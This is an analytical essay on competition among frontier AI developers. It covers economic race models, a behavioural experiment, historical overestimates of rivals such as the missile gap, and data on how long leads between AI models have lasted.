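In another version of the model, a firm's new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time before it deploys them. A firm that has agreed to pace can then race in secret until its rival notices. If safety research advances at half of full speed, four months of secret racing add two months' worth of full-speed progress to the firm's lead. The rival may then race too, but too late to undo that advantage.

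Joint pacing can't hold when the effective hazard is low, however short the delay, but it can hold when the hazard is high, however long the delay. When the hazard is in between and can't rise above the upper cutoff, pacing holds only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to an evaluator such as METR that works inside the company.

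Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of rivals usually adds to the danger, so the two results seem to conflict. They differ because a team that chooses only once can't use what it learns about a close rival to arrange a joint slowdown, and can only cut its own precautions. Firms that choose repeatedly, as real developers do, can slow down on the condition that the other does the same, but each has to be able to check that the other has slowed down. The large gap between developers' public and internal models makes this hard to check, which gives even a leader that would prefer to slow down a reason to race.

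### More firms in the race

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people do. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of getting there first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe. If more firms share the same total resources, the industry shifts toward speed and the risk of catastrophe rises.

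They also find that above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar "suicide region", in which firms deploy as fast as possible despite an expected loss.

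This reasoning helps to explain why some executives warn about AI while building it as fast as they can. But it applies better to a follower than to a firm with a clear lead. A follower barely changes the risk by dropping out. A leader that pauses holds back the most advanced AI system anywhere, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model the danger depends only on that system. The pause therefore reduces everyone's risk at least until the rival catches up, so a leader has less excuse for claiming that its restraint would change nothing.

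Slowing down can be in a leader's own interest. UChicago Harris reports that if one firm credibly commits to more safety and less speed, its competitors should slow down as well, and all of them may end up better off. This depends on the commitment being credible, and a pause that the company can cancel a week later is not very credible.

Economists disagree about whether more firms always increase the danger. In an earlier model by Polborn (2025), the danger arises once there are at least two competitors, and adding more makes the players less reckless. The most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can last in this model. If that is right, a leader has more to fear from one careless rival than from several careful ones.

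### How much of the hurry comes from competition

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to quantify the tradeoff between speed and caution. In the paper's model, three companies go through a "takeoff" period, which starts with an AI system that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to devote to capability research. Arriving earlier improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of the three destroys what all of them stand to gain.

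When the companies race, each puts half of its computing power into capability research. The takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximizes their joint payoff, capability research gets 0.06% of their computing power, the takeoff lasts 69 months, and the risk falls to 6%.

The gap comes from how much safety each side demands in return for waiting. Gan adds up the hazard over the whole takeoff and calculates how much another month's delay must reduce that total for a company to accept the delay. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough to make up for getting the money later. A racing company demands 0.083, about 33 times as much. Of that, 0.0025 again makes up for the delay in getting the money, 0.005 arises because each company counts only a third of the hazard it creates, and the remaining 0.075 comes from the contest for the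 prize.

Gan calculated that last figure by assuming that racing companies put 50% of their computing power into capability research, then finding the strength of the contest that would make this their best choice. The 18 months and the 75% risk are also assumptions, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to make companies race at this speed if nothing else were pushing them. It can't show that competition is what makes them do so. If overconfidence or impatient investors also speed companies up, the calculation counts their effect as part of the contest.

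Even on these assumptions, the contest's share of the extra risk depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If Gan first makes each company count all the hazard it creates, removing the contest closes only the last 39%. The average is 65%. With a 25% risk of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75%, the figures are 69% and 20%, with an average of 44%. Competition matters in every version, but the model provides no basis for choosing one of these percentages over the others.

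Gan's companies also start level, so the model is better at explaining why an industry races than why its leader does. In the model, a company that arrives a year before two rivals that are level with each other wins the prize 55% of the time, compared with a third if all three arrive together. By the same formula, arriving four months early raises its chance to about 40%. A leader could reasonably give up that modest gain for safety if it thought the danger was serious.

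In the model, one company can reduce the risk by slowing down alone. If it cuts its research share to 0.06%, its two rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That is about a quarter of the reduction the common rule achieves. But the rivals' reaction depends on the size of the prize. If the prize is small enough, they respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up.

No leader could wait the extra 51 months that the common rule calls for. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the AI Futures Project expects the closest rival country to need about a year to catch a leader that stopped completely. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) similarly assumes that a leading country can pause alone for 12 months before the follower overtakes it. If Gan limits the delay to 12 months, the best common rule gives a takeoff of 30 months and a 47% risk. Most of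 the full rule's benefit therefore comes from waiting much longer than a lead would allow.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

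In Gan's model, the accord doesn't slow the race. It has no speed limit or penalties, so each company gains as much from hurrying as before. Audits might push companies to do more safety research, but more capability research would offset part of the benefit. When Gan raises every company's safety share from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the companies also raise their capability share from 50% to 75%, leaving less for customers. The risk falls from 75% to about 54%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, it would be about 4%.

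The prediction that companies would take so much computing power from their customers is hard to believe, because Gan leaves out the revenue that customers bring in. But the central point doesn't depend on that prediction. A company that hurries to beat its rivals still has the same reason to hurry after signing a promise about audits.

The accord could still help in a way that Gan doesn't model. If audits showed each company how far its rivals' internal models had come, a company could race unnoticed for less time, which makes pacing easier in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish the audit results.

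### How people behave when they are ahead

In all these models, competitors are assumed to calculate well. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them to play companies developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize worth far more than any single round.

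A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The researchers registered two main predictions before the experiment, and the data supported neither. People didn't play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. Their attitude to risk, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices either.

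The result about leaders comes from a later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This agrees with the simple theory, but the evidence is weak. The p-value, the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if there were really none, was 0.048, just under the usual limit of 0.05. It rose to 0.113 when the researchers left out each player's first-round choice. Trying several analyses will sometimes produce a result like this by luck.

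The effect also disappeared among players who had just chosen Unsafe while their opponent chose Safe. If anything, these players chose Unsafe slightly more often when their lead was larger. A developer that got ahead by rushing may resemble them more than it resembles the careful players, although a game of about nine rounds is a poor guide to a company's habits.

Players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment earned their leads through their own earlier choices rather than by random assignment, so bolder people may have been ahead more often. The rules also gave leaders a special reason to be careful, because a setback could hit only a player who won or tied. A player who could no longer catch up could choose Unsafe in every round and collect the higher payment without risk, whereas an AI disaster would also harm companies that had fallen behind.

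The opponent's last move predicted behavior better. Seeing the opponent choose Unsafe raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 80% when the two players were level and the player had just chosen Safe. This finding is also exploratory, but its p-value was 0.002. It supports the idea that restraint depends on what people expect from their rivals.

### What has to fail for a leader to keep racing

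In the simplest model, a leader spends its whole lead on safety even at full enmity, when it regards a rival's victory as no better than a disaster. Fear of a bad rival therefore can't fully explain why a real leader hurries. The leader must also be unsure that it can slow down and still win.

The leader might be unsure of its lead because it misjudges the gap. If a leader with a capability of 0.8 believed its rival's capability was 0.75 when it was actually 0.6, it would choose a safety level of 0.05, even though the real gap would allow 0.2. Or the leader might judge today's gap correctly but expect to lose its lead before it can use it, for example because rivals copy its methods. The model doesn't include this possibility, since every team keeps its capability until the race is over.

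A leader confident of its position may still race if speed brings rewards beyond first place. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each further advance raises profits, so a leader keeps going when it thinks the danger is low. Real companies may have a stronger incentive to keep going than the model suggests if they need fast growth to satisfy investors or keep customers. But a leader would have less reason to take risks for first place if it accepted the argument in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that the winner might not gain a decisive advantage over the losers.

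Some leaders think the danger is high but may still race, because they expect no rival to slow down with them or can't tell whether one has. They may also doubt that safety researchers would use the extra time well. In Gan's model, if safety research produces no new knowledge, even a rule common to all the companies doesn't slow them down, because delay only adds months of exposure to dangerous models.

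Finally, every model treats a company as one decision-maker that receives the profits and suffers the loss. But the people who set the pace at a real company may get a large share of the rewards for speed and bear only a small share of the harm from a disaster, so they could race even when the company as a whole would do better to wait.

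## Do leaders overestimate how close their rivals are?

A leader's willingness to slow down depends on how far ahead it thinks it is. A developer that is six months ahead but believes it is one month ahead will expect a three-month delay to put it behind, however much its executives care about safety.

Secrecy makes it easy to misjudge rivals, because developers keep their best models to themselves. A company that can't see a rival's internal model may be as likely to guess too low as too high, but a leader with several rivals tends to overestimate how close they are because it worries about whichever one looks closest. Suppose five rivals are each six months behind, and the leader independently judges each one to be either four or eight months behind, with equal probability. The chance that at least one of the five looks only four months behind is 97%. A leader that takes the most alarming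 estimate at face value will nearly always think its lead is shorter than it is, even though its estimates are right on average.

A leader can also hurry without overestimating its rivals. If it thinks its lead is equally likely to be two, six or ten months, its average estimate of six months may be right, but a three-month delay would still carry a one-in-three chance of losing first place. A company that can't accept that risk will act as if its lead were two months, which looks the same from outside as overestimating a rival.

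### What a false belief costs in a race model

In the 2013 race model by Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of that model, but the competitors are two countries and the outcome depends partly on luck. A country whose score is higher by d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. If m is close to zero, each country has about an even chance whatever it does, but if m is very large, even a tiny advantage settles the race.

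The countries in this model may lack information, but they never believe anything false. The model's formulas still allow a rough calculation of how much a false belief would reduce safety. At full enmity, each side's best safety level is 1/(m × its own chance of losing). If a leader has a capability of 0.8, its rival has 0.6, and m = 20, the leader has a 24% chance of losing in equilibrium, so it chooses a safety level of 1/(20 × 0.24), or 0.21. If it wrongly thinks the rival is equally capable, it puts its chance of losing at 50% and chooses 0.10.

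| Decisiveness (m) | How often a score advantage of 0.1 wins | Leader's safety level if it knows the gap | Leader's safety level if it thinks the rival is level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62% | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 73% | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 88% | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 40 | 98% | 0.18 | 0.05 |

Overestimating a rival does little harm when luck matters a lot, but in the most decisive race it makes the leader drop almost three quarters of its precautions. The mistake is therefore most dangerous at a company that also believes a tiny advantage will decide the race.

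As in the 2013 model, knowing a rival's true capability can make the race safer or more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the effect depends partly on decisiveness (m). In one example with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6, and more dangerous above that. They cite the early space race as a case in which learning a rival's true capability caused alarm. The American government had underestimated the Soviet satellite program and had not prioritized speed in its own. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, President Eisenhower made the American program a priority again, and it launched its first satellite less than four months later.

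*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two countries that learn about a technology over time. In each round, a country can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the strongest version it can build. A country that is hopelessly far behind waits. But one that is behind, strongly averse to losing and still able to win with inferior technology will gamble on it. The leader may then take more risk itself, to end the race before its rival causes a disaster. If the two are level, both may hold back, because each has a fair chance of winning without gambling.

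A leader might therefore be more careful if it wrongly believed its rival had caught up, but it would hurry if it believed a weak rival was desperate and capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a 2021 version of this work for the claim that overestimating a rival adds to the danger. In the 2022 version, however, each side observes the other's level of knowledge, so neither can overestimate it, and the model offers only indirect evidence about leaders who misjudge their rivals.

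Disclosure might work better as part of a bargain. *The IAEA Solution* models a bargain in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. In a similar bargain between AI companies, the laggard would gain something from admitting how far behind it was.

### The missile gap

The best-documented overestimate of a rival dates from the late 1950s, when American officials believed that the Soviet Union was about to build far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States. Howard Stoertz of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) later reviewed what went wrong in an account included in the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970).

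| Date of the estimate | Soviet ICBMs or launchers |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 possible between mid-1960 and mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 probable in mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 at that time |
| Later count of the first generation | 4 |

The last figure comes from a later intelligence estimate, published by the State Department, which puts the first-generation missiles at a single site. The 1960 forecast was 35 to 50 times too high. The analysts had disagreed, but not widely enough for their estimates to include the actual number. According to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, every member of the intelligence board thought more than 200 missiles unlikely, and the Air Force's intelligence chief expected a number near the top of the range. The Air Force stood to gain from a large American missile program. The Army's analysts, who had less to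 gain, often argued for lower figures.

The analysts knew the missile quite well because they could monitor test firings, but they could hardly see how many the Soviet Union was producing or where it was putting them. So they reasoned from what Soviet factories could do and how useful the missiles would be, and they decided that a lack of firm evidence of deployment didn't mean no missiles had been deployed. In April 1960 a working group reported that it had found only one operational site, the test range at Tyuratam. The official forecast had hardly changed by the presidential election that November.

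Soviet leaders encouraged the mistake. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that Premier Nikita Khrushchev boasted his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The CIA review concluded that the Soviet government had in fact decided in 1958 to deploy only a few of the first, cumbersome missiles and wait for a better model. The Americans had badly misjudged Soviet plans, though their view of Soviet capabilities was roughly right.

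AI developers are in a similar position. They can buy access to a rival's released model and test it, but they can't see how much computing power the rival is giving to its next one or when it plans to release it. They also hear one another's boasts, which are meant to impress investors and customers. But they are better informed than the CIA was, because researchers often move between companies and bring with them a good idea of their old employer's progress.

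The United States kept building missiles after it learned that the missile gap did not exist. In 1961 it had about 40 ICBMs to the Soviet Union's four. By 1965 it had more than 1,000, although its intelligence agencies by then expected only 250 to 350 Soviet launchers. Fear of a missile gap helped start the American program, but it can't account for most of the missiles.

### The German bomb and the Soviet bomb

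The physicists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb feared that Germany would build one first. German scientists had discovered nuclear fission, and nobody outside Germany knew how far they had got. According to *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on illusory races, the German government decided against a full bomb program in June 1942. It expected the work to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and it needed the materials and workers elsewhere. The American project went ahead and cost 0.4% of the country's economic output in its peak year.

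The Americans overestimated Germany's progress toward a bomb, but in the first years of the Manhattan Project this was more a precaution than a mistake. They had no good information, and a German bomb would have been a catastrophe for them. In November 1944, Allied investigators in Strasbourg found papers showing that Germany had no bomb and was not close to one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project the next month, but nearly all his colleagues stayed.

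Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States tested its first bomb ten weeks later. The war with Japan gave the government a new reason to continue, and it had already spent almost $2 billion. Edward Teller had worried early on that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Other scientists on the project calculated that this was very unlikely, but Emery-Xu and colleagues write that some of those scientists remained uneasy until the test. Albert Einstein, who had signed the letter that first alerted President Roosevelt to the possibility of an atomic bomb, said in 1947 that if he had known Germany would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb".

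Governments have also underestimated their rivals. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb on August 29, 1949. Some Americans had estimated that this would take a decade from the end of the war, and that summer the CIA still thought mid-1953 the most likely date. The surprise helped push President Truman to order work on the much more powerful hydrogen bomb to go ahead five months later. A leader that underestimates its rival may relax for a while, but it can quickly start to hurry when it discovers its mistake.

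*Are you really in a race?* also describes a case in which the rival had stopped. In 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, and it destroyed its stockpile. The essay argues that Soviet leaders assumed the Americans were cheating, and that this was part of why they built the largest biological weapons program in history. An AI company that paused could face the same disbelief unless outsiders could verify the pause.

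These cases show that intelligent people with large budgets can be very wrong about a rival. They can't show how often it happens, because the essay picked most of them for being mistaken races.

### What AI developers have believed about each other

OpenAI seems to have launched ChatGPT partly because of a rumor. The Atlantic reported in November 2023 that OpenAI staff had heard in the fall of 2022 that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. OpenAI's managers then told employees to release one within weeks. The rumor was accurate, but Anthropic was holding back its chatbot, Claude. Like the American missile analysts, OpenAI was right about its rival's capability but wrong about its plans. Still, OpenAI could not have been sure that Anthropic would keep waiting, and it had other reasons to hurry because it wanted the first popular chatbot.

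The most alarm about a rival came in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. The model, which worked through problems step by step before answering, roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on many mathematics and programming tests. Arbel and Tokson note that o1 had come out only four months earlier. A week after R1's release, the chip maker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and Meta reportedly set up "war rooms" to work out DeepSeek's methods.

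Part of this reaction came from comparing R1 with OpenAI's o1 rather than o3, a much stronger successor that OpenAI had announced a month before R1 appeared but didn't release in full until April. Many people also misread DeepSeek's cost figures. The company had said that the final training run of V3, the model it built R1 on, cost less than $6 million, and that this figure left out earlier research and experiments. Amodei wrote at the end of January that V3 was close to American models seven to ten months older. He was arguing for tighter chip export limits at the time, and a closer rival might have made those limits look useless.

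Altman responded that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI launched a smaller model, o3-mini, on January 31, but ten days before the panic, Altman had already promised it for around that date, so the alarm changed the date little, if at all. The alarm may have changed other release dates. R1 clearly made an impression on Altman, because he also told users that OpenAI would keep less of a lead than in earlier years.

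American officials have tended to describe China as very close. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said in June 2025 that Chinese models were perhaps three to six months behind. The research group Epoch AI has calculated an average lag of about seven months since 2023, so he somewhat overestimated how close China was. The gap in computing power looks much larger. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three quarters of the capacity in the large AI computing clusters it had tracked, and China about 15%.

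A follower with a fifth of the leader's chips may still match a released model within months, because it already knows that the approach works and can copy parts of it. Someone who looked only at chips would therefore have been surprised by R1. Moving ahead is harder, since the follower has to find the next advance itself with less computing power for experiments. Arbel and Tokson caution that o1 moved the contest toward algorithms, where Chinese laboratories could innovate, not just follow. Even so, someone who concluded from R1 that China was about to overtake the United States was probably overestimating China.

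A belief that a rival is close can also be self-fulfilling. Arbel and Tokson argue that when one country speeds up for fear of the other, the other takes this as a threat and speeds up too. Each side can then cite the other's spending as evidence that it was right all along.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Few developers publish forecasts about specific rivals, but many people have forecast AI progress in general. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared such forecasts with 18 months of results. The public and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting political events, greatly underestimated progress. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. Todd forecast that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had solved 94% by September.

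A leader that shared this view would have underestimated its rivals by expecting everyone to need more time than they did. But Todd found that the people who run AI companies made the opposite error and were slightly too optimistic, and suggests that readers would have done well to stretch a six-month prediction to between six and 18 months. If executives judge their rivals in the same way, a competitor they expect to catch up in six months may need up to 18.

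That step is speculative. Executives' predictions are often partly advertising for their own companies, and they have less reason to flatter a competitor. Forecasters have also done better over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the actual score was 40.7%, although forecasters were about 20 percentage points too low on a test of hacking skills. Estimates of a lead usually extend only months ahead, so there is less room for this kind of error.

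### Companies that neglect their rivals

Research on business suggests that companies often think too little about their competitors. In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo had people decide whether to enter a market with room for only a few profitable firms. How well entrants did depended on luck in some rounds and on their puzzle or quiz scores in others. More people entered when skill mattered. The difference was largest among volunteers who had signed up knowing skill would count, apparently because they forgot that the others had signed up for the same reason. Many expected the entrants to lose money overall but thought they would make money themselves.

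Edward Zajac and Max Bazerman had argued similarly in *Blind Spots in Industry and Competitor Analysis* (1991). They thought managers give too little thought to what competitors will decide, and that this helps explain why industries build too many factories and companies overpay for acquisitions.

If AI executives make these mistakes, they probably overestimate their leads. That should make them more relaxed, but it could also make them hurry. A leader that expects a quick release to put it two months further ahead, and ignores the chance that its rival will speed up in response, overestimates the benefit of speed. It may also overlook the chance that its rival would slow down if the leader did. Still, findings about students and managers entering ordinary markets may not apply to a handful of AI companies that watch one another's launches closely.

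### How much of the haste can error explain?

Mistakes about rivals probably explain some hurried decisions, especially those that companies make within days of a rumor or a launch. They explain years of haste less well, because the known errors about AI rivals are small compared with the missile gap error. An executive who thought China was three months behind, when it was actually seven, would still believe there were three months to use for caution.

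Accurate beliefs about rivals haven't reliably produced caution either. In January 2025, Amodei put DeepSeek 7 to 10 months behind, close to Epoch AI's average, and Anthropic isn't known to have delayed any training that year. In November 2026, he put Chinese developers 6 to 12 months behind, and this time Anthropic delayed pretraining. His estimate had barely changed, so something else must have changed his mind, most likely the growing danger of the models. But Anthropic was also competing with OpenAI, and its view of how close OpenAI was may have changed more.

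OpenAI's yearlong lead after GPT-4 is harder to judge. Google said in May 2023 that it was training Gemini, a new family of models, but didn't release the largest version until the following February. If OpenAI's executives expected it in the fall, they would have thought their lead was about half as long as it turned out to be. That would help explain why they launched products so fast and perhaps why they were so reluctant to give the alignment team its chips. Their internal forecasts from that year would show whether they expected Gemini that early. But even a six-month lead would have left time for some extra testing, unless they thought it would disappear as soon as they slowed down.

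## Does a lead last long enough to be worth spending?

OpenAI's lead after GPT-4 was much longer than any developer has had since, so a leader that now expects a rival to overtake it within weeks may be right.

### How long leads have lasted

Epoch AI combines more than 50 tests of language models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and has counted how many days each top-scoring model kept first place. GPT-4 kept it for 352 days and OpenAI's o1 for 98. The models that led after GPT-4, up to June 2026, kept it for a median of about seven weeks.

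That figure understates how long companies led, because some of these models lost first place to newer models from the same company. OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024 and overtook it with o1 in December, but the company stayed in front for 194 days in total. A better measure of a lead is the time until another company matches the model's score. In the table, Epoch AI reports the first two figures directly, and the rest follow from its scores and release dates.

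| Leading model | First rival on general sale to match it | Days |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI), March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 352 |
| o1 (OpenAI), December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 98 |
| GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI), October 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google), November 2025 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI), December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 56 |
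| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI), March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 84 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI), April 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic), 0.3 points short | 47 |

The five most recent leads lasted between three and twelve weeks, but these figures are rough. Epoch AI puts GPT-5.4 Pro's score between 155 and 165, a range equal to more than eight months of progress at the recent rate of about 14 points a year. Epoch AI also counts any higher score as a change of leader, so some leads would last longer if it counted only clear differences in score.

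American leads over Chinese developers are longer. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max scored 153.2 in May 2026, a level Google had reached six months earlier with Gemini 3 Pro. The gap between closed models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run, is similar, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 152.7 in June, seven months after Gemini 3 Pro passed that level. DeepSeek took eight and a half months to nearly match GPT-5.

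These gaps fit Amodei's estimate that American developers rarely lead one another by more than a few months, or Chinese developers by more than 6 to 12 months. For a company worried only about China, a six-week delay would use up about a quarter of a six-month lead. The same delay would have used up all of GPT-5 Pro's lead over Google.

### Claude Fable 5.2's four months

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the company's new flagship on November 9. Epoch AI scored Fable 5.2 at 174, five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At 14 points a year, a five-point lead equals a little over four months of progress. Anyone who did this calculation on release day would have thought that Anthropic could spend three months on extra testing and still be first.

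Eight days later, Epoch AI reported that a new OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had roughly tied with Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second on a different index, so Anthropic may have kept a small lead, but one much shorter than four months.

Part of the error comes from assuming the old rate of progress. Epoch AI finds that progress has sped up on three of four measures of capability, and at twice the old rate, five points would equal only about two months of progress. The larger mistake was to compare Fable 5.2 with OpenAI's last release when OpenAI was about to release something better. A developer's public score stays flat for weeks or months, then jumps when it releases a better model. OpenAI must have nearly finished GPT-6.2 Astra by November 9, but outsiders could see only the older model.

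If Anthropic had delayed the release of Fable 5.2 by three months, OpenAI would have had the best public model for most of that time, unless a third company had released a better one. Anthropic would have lost sales, but it might have kept all of its internal lead.

### How rivals catch up

Rivals catch up partly through their own research and partly by learning what the leader knows, sometimes from its publications. Google's researchers described the transformer, the design behind most current language models, in a 2017 paper. OpenAI then used it to overtake Google, as Arbel and Tokson recount. Leading developers now publish much less about their methods, but a release can still reveal that an approach works, which is the most useful fact. OpenAI explained little about o1, but rivals learned from its success that letting a model reason for longer was worth the effort, so they could move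 researchers onto that approach with much less risk.

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a rival's model. It lets a follower get the stronger model's answers without having to work out how to produce them. Arbel and Tokson write that Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily reach, so a developer can't find such accounts just by looking for heavy use.

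Departing staff can also shorten a lead. Anthropic's founders all worked at OpenAI before starting the company in 2021, and three years later Anthropic ended GPT-4's lead. California, where both companies have their headquarters, does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor.

A company with enough money can also reach the front by buying computing power, because chip makers and cloud providers sell to the leader's rivals too. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, released Grok 4 in July 2025 and matched the score of OpenAI's o3 less than three months after o3's full release. Epoch AI's estimates, which it labels speculative, suggest that xAI used more than seven times as much computation to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5. A leader can also lose its place to a rival that needs less computation. DeepSeek reached nearly the same score as GPT-5 with about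 a seventh of the computation.

Some kinds of caution slow these leaks. Competitors can't distill a model they can't access, and they learn less from an unannounced success, so a leader that delays a release also protects its internal lead. Better security makes theft harder, and Arbel and Tokson note at least one known breach of a major AI company. A pause in training doesn't protect the lead in this way, because staff can still leave and rivals can still buy chips.

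### Hurry or caution?

A short lead seems to be a reason to release quickly. If a rival will match a new model in seven weeks, a company that holds it back that long may never have the best model on sale. Customers the company wins by releasing at once may also stay after the lead has gone.

But a company that will lose first place in seven weeks anyway can give up little more than those seven weeks by being careful. Its rival may not stay in front for long either. When Google took first place from OpenAI in November 2025, OpenAI regained it in 23 days. An executive who thinks the company's own leads are fragile should expect a rival's to be fragile too, so losing first place need not be a disaster.

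The effect of a pause on a lead also depends on how the rival is catching up. Suppose a leader is four months ahead and stops development for three months. A rival that does its own research at the leader's usual speed closes the gap to one month, and the gap stays there after the leader resumes. A rival that can only copy, and needs four months to copy each advance, also closes the gap to one month. But a month later it has copied everything the leader knew when the pause began, and it has nothing new to copy for the next three months. By the end of those three months, the leader is four months ahead again.

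Real rivals both copy and do research. A Chinese company that relies on distillation is probably closer to the pure copier than OpenAI is, so Anthropic would find it harder to regain lost lead time against OpenAI than against that company. This is another reason a pause could set a leader back more against American companies than against Chinese ones.

In his second essay on pacing, as summarized by Mowshowitz, Amodei argues that the American advantage over China is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Lifland (2026) replies in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that getting the risk very low will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He still wants developers to pause as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If negotiations failed, he would want developers to resume as slowly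 as they could without losing to China.

The two men disagree mainly about how much time safety needs. A six-month lead is long enough to tighten security and test a model thoroughly, but not to finish research that takes many years.

Between American companies, even a modest precaution can take longer than the lead. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei wants a law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic itself waits 14 days. Four of the five most recent leads in the table were shorter than 60 days, so without a law that made its American rivals wait too, a developer that waited 60 days could expect a rival to match its model before the wait ended.

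### Does AI-assisted research make leads grow?

All this assumes that a company that falls behind can catch up. It might not be able to if the leader uses its models to speed up its research, which produces stronger models that speed it up further. Losing a few months early on could then put a company permanently behind.

The best public evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR's staff held about fifteen interviews at Anthropic and examined internal data on test scores, training and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses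 gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling the pace of AI progress takes a much larger increase in research work. Models improve because developers use more computing power and find better training methods. If computing power keeps growing at the same rate, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding those methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, doubling the rate of improvement through work alone takes four times as much work, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Cotra raises her estimate to about ten because researchers find the easiest ideas first. This is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report.

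Cotra doubts that any amount of hiring could have sped Anthropic up this much. A rival without comparable models could therefore fall far behind, but it might not if it gets them a few months after Anthropic does.

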